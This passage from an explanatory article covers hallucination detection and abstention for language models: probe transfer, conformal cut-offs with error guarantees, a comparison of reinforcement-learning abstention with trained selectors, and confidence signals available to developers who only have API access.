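The type of task also matters. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied documents, and tested them on another collection, HaluEval. The probes scored 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering, but only 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. The lower dialogue scores are probably because RAGTruth contains no dialogue. But it does contain summaries, so training on the same type of task was not enough for the probes to score well.

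Probes transfer even less well to a different model. *CHORD* (2026) trained three kinds of probe on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral 3 8B. Each worked well on the model it was trained on but fell close to chance on the others, so a developer who switches models will probably need to train a new probe.

### Setting a cut-off with an error guarantee

Any of these signals needs a cut-off below which the system declines to answer. Conformal abstention uses questions with known answers to set the cut-off, to limit how often users receive a wrong answer. The method doesn't depend on how the confidence score is computed, so it works with semantic entropy, token probabilities or a probe.

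Suppose a company has 199 such questions and wants no more than 5% of all questions to produce a wrong answer that reaches the user. Software ranks the model's 199 answers by confidence and lowers the cut-off as far as it can without letting through more than nine wrong ones. In general, with $n$ questions, $k$ wrong answers let through and a target of $\alpha$, the rule is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha, \qquad\text{here}\qquad \frac{9+1}{199+1} = 5\%$$

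The added 1 allows for the next user's question, which the model might get wrong. With that question included, the pool has 200 questions. The company's cut-off is at least as strict as the most lenient one that would let through at most ten wrong answers from all 200. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 200, so the chance that its answer is one of those ten is at most 10/200, or 5%.

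The guarantee covers all questions, including those the system declines. Suppose the system answers 90 of the 199 questions and gets nine wrong. Its error rate is then 4.5% across all questions but 10% across those it answers, and the 10% is what matters to someone reading an answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction.

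The guarantee holds even when the confidence score is poor, but the system declines more questions. Self-consistent errors are the extreme case. If 12 of the 199 answers are wrong and have a semantic entropy of 0, any entropy cut-off that removes them also removes every other answer, so the company could meet its 5% target only by answering nothing.

A change in the kind of questions breaks the guarantee. If the company sets its cut-off on popular trivia and users then ask about obscure people, the new question is no longer equally likely to be any of the 200. More wrong answers may pass, and nothing in the calculation shows this.

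Terven and colleagues' results show how large the effect can be, although they set their cut-off by ordinary calibration, which has no such guarantee. They asked Qwen3-14B whether each of its answers was true and used 500 TriviaQA questions to convert the token probabilities into a chance that the answer was right. With a cut-off of 65%, the system answered 40% of new TriviaQA questions and got 23% of those wrong. With the same cut-off, it answered 21% of the questions in NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google, and got 63% of those wrong.

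The true error rates are lower, because the automatic grader rejected any answer that didn't match a listed one. In a check of 62 responses it had marked wrong, 40 were right. The sample wasn't representative, so we can't use it to correct the totals.

### Learning to abstain or selecting answers afterwards

Terven and colleagues' October 2026 study aimed mainly to compare two ways of improving abstention. One trains the model to answer or say "I don't know". The other leaves the model unchanged and trains a separate selector to decide which of the model's answers to show.

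Both rescale the error penalty from the *Nature* study. At a threshold $t$, a right answer earns $1-t$, a wrong one loses $t$, and an abstention earns 0.

For the first approach, they trained four variants of Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning, three times each. For the second, they collected four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and trained a copy of the model to predict which were right. They then calibrated this selector on the 500 separate questions. The table averages results at thresholds of 65% and 85%, which they had not used in the reinforcement learning. Scores are points per 100 questions.

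| Method | TriviaQA score | Answered | Wrong among answers | NQ-Open score | Answered | Wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | −14.1 | 79% | 43% | −27.9 | 57% | 74% |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | 0.9 | 28% | 22% | −2.3 | 10% | 49% |
| Untrained model's check of its answer, calibrated | 2.4 | 20% | 23% | −3.1 | 11% | 64% |
| Trained selector | 4.2 | 31% | 15% | −1.2 | 10% | 43% |
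| Always abstaining | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – |

On TriviaQA, the selector scored higher than the calibrated check in all three training runs. On average, the selector answered more questions, and a smaller share of its answers were wrong. Most of the extra answers came at the 85% threshold, where the calibrated check let through only two answers out of 2,000.

The reinforcement learning results varied so much between runs that Terven and colleagues could not tell which variant was best. One possible problem is that the training method compares each reply's reward with the average reward of other replies to the same question. If all of those replies are answers, the threshold term $-t$ is the same in every reward and cancels out. The threshold therefore affects what the model learns only when some replies are abstentions.

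This doesn't show that selection is better in general. The selector learned from 2,000 questions and each reinforcement learning run from 504, and other researchers have had more success with different training. But selection was also faster here, taking about 40 minutes per run compared with two hours for reinforcement learning.

On NQ-Open, neither approach did better than always abstaining. The selector ranked the answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.65 for the untrained model's check, but a given score no longer corresponded to the same chance of being right. Moon's cut-off failed in the same way when moved from TriviaQA to PopQA. A few hundred checked answers to the new kind of question might therefore be enough to correct the cut-off without retraining the selector.

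### What a developer can do without token probabilities

Most companies use leading models through an API, which lets their software send questions and receive replies. The data returned with each reply limits which of these methods they can use. According to Wang and Zhang, many mainstream commercial models are available only through APIs that provide neither token probabilities nor internal activity. Providers can also change what they return. GPT-4's API did not return token probabilities when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, but did by the time they published. Developers therefore need to check each model's documentation, and it is risky to build a product that depends on a signal the provider could withdraw.

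Repeated sampling works with any API, because the text-only version of semantic entropy needs only the answers. A developer can also ask the model for several possible answers with a confidence for each. This helps because models often give high confidence to answers that can't all be true, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found with multiple-choice options. DiNCo, one of the methods that Wang and Zhang tested, corrects for this by dividing the confidence in the chosen answer by the sum of all the confidences. If a model gives 90% to 3 July, 60% to 15 June and 30% to 1 January, the corrected confidence in 3 July is 0.9/1.8, or 50%. DiNCo then averages this figure with a measure of how well repeated answers agree.

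Another option is to run the closed model's answer through an open model and use the open model's signals instead. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this measures the open model's uncertainty about the text, which can mislead if the two models differ in knowledge or style.

A second model can help detect self-consistent errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made such an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. For detecting Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.83 for a probe on Qwen2.5-7B itself. The Llama probe needed only the question and Qwen's answer, so this approach could also work for a closed model. However, it requires labeled examples for training, and a 70-billion-parameter model is expensive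 to run.

A developer can also check answers against retrieved documents. To save money, the software can search only when sampled answers disagree. Xie and colleagues built a similar system that searched only when token-based confidence was low, then compared the answers produced with and without the documents and kept the one with higher confidence.

That last step is risky if the documents are wrong. Zhou and colleagues had a language model rewrite the supporting passages for 3,000 questions to include plausible falsehoods. Given these passages, the models they tested often gave consistently wrong answers, even to questions they had mostly answered correctly before, and their uncertainty stayed low or fell. Asking the question again after the search would not expose such an error, because the model would keep repeating the falsehood. Software can instead compare the answer given after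 the search with those given before it, and send the case to a person if they conflict.

If the software searches only when the samples disagree, it also fails to check errors that the model repeats in every sample. For a drug dose or a court citation, where a single error can do serious harm, the software should look up the answer even when all ten samples agree.
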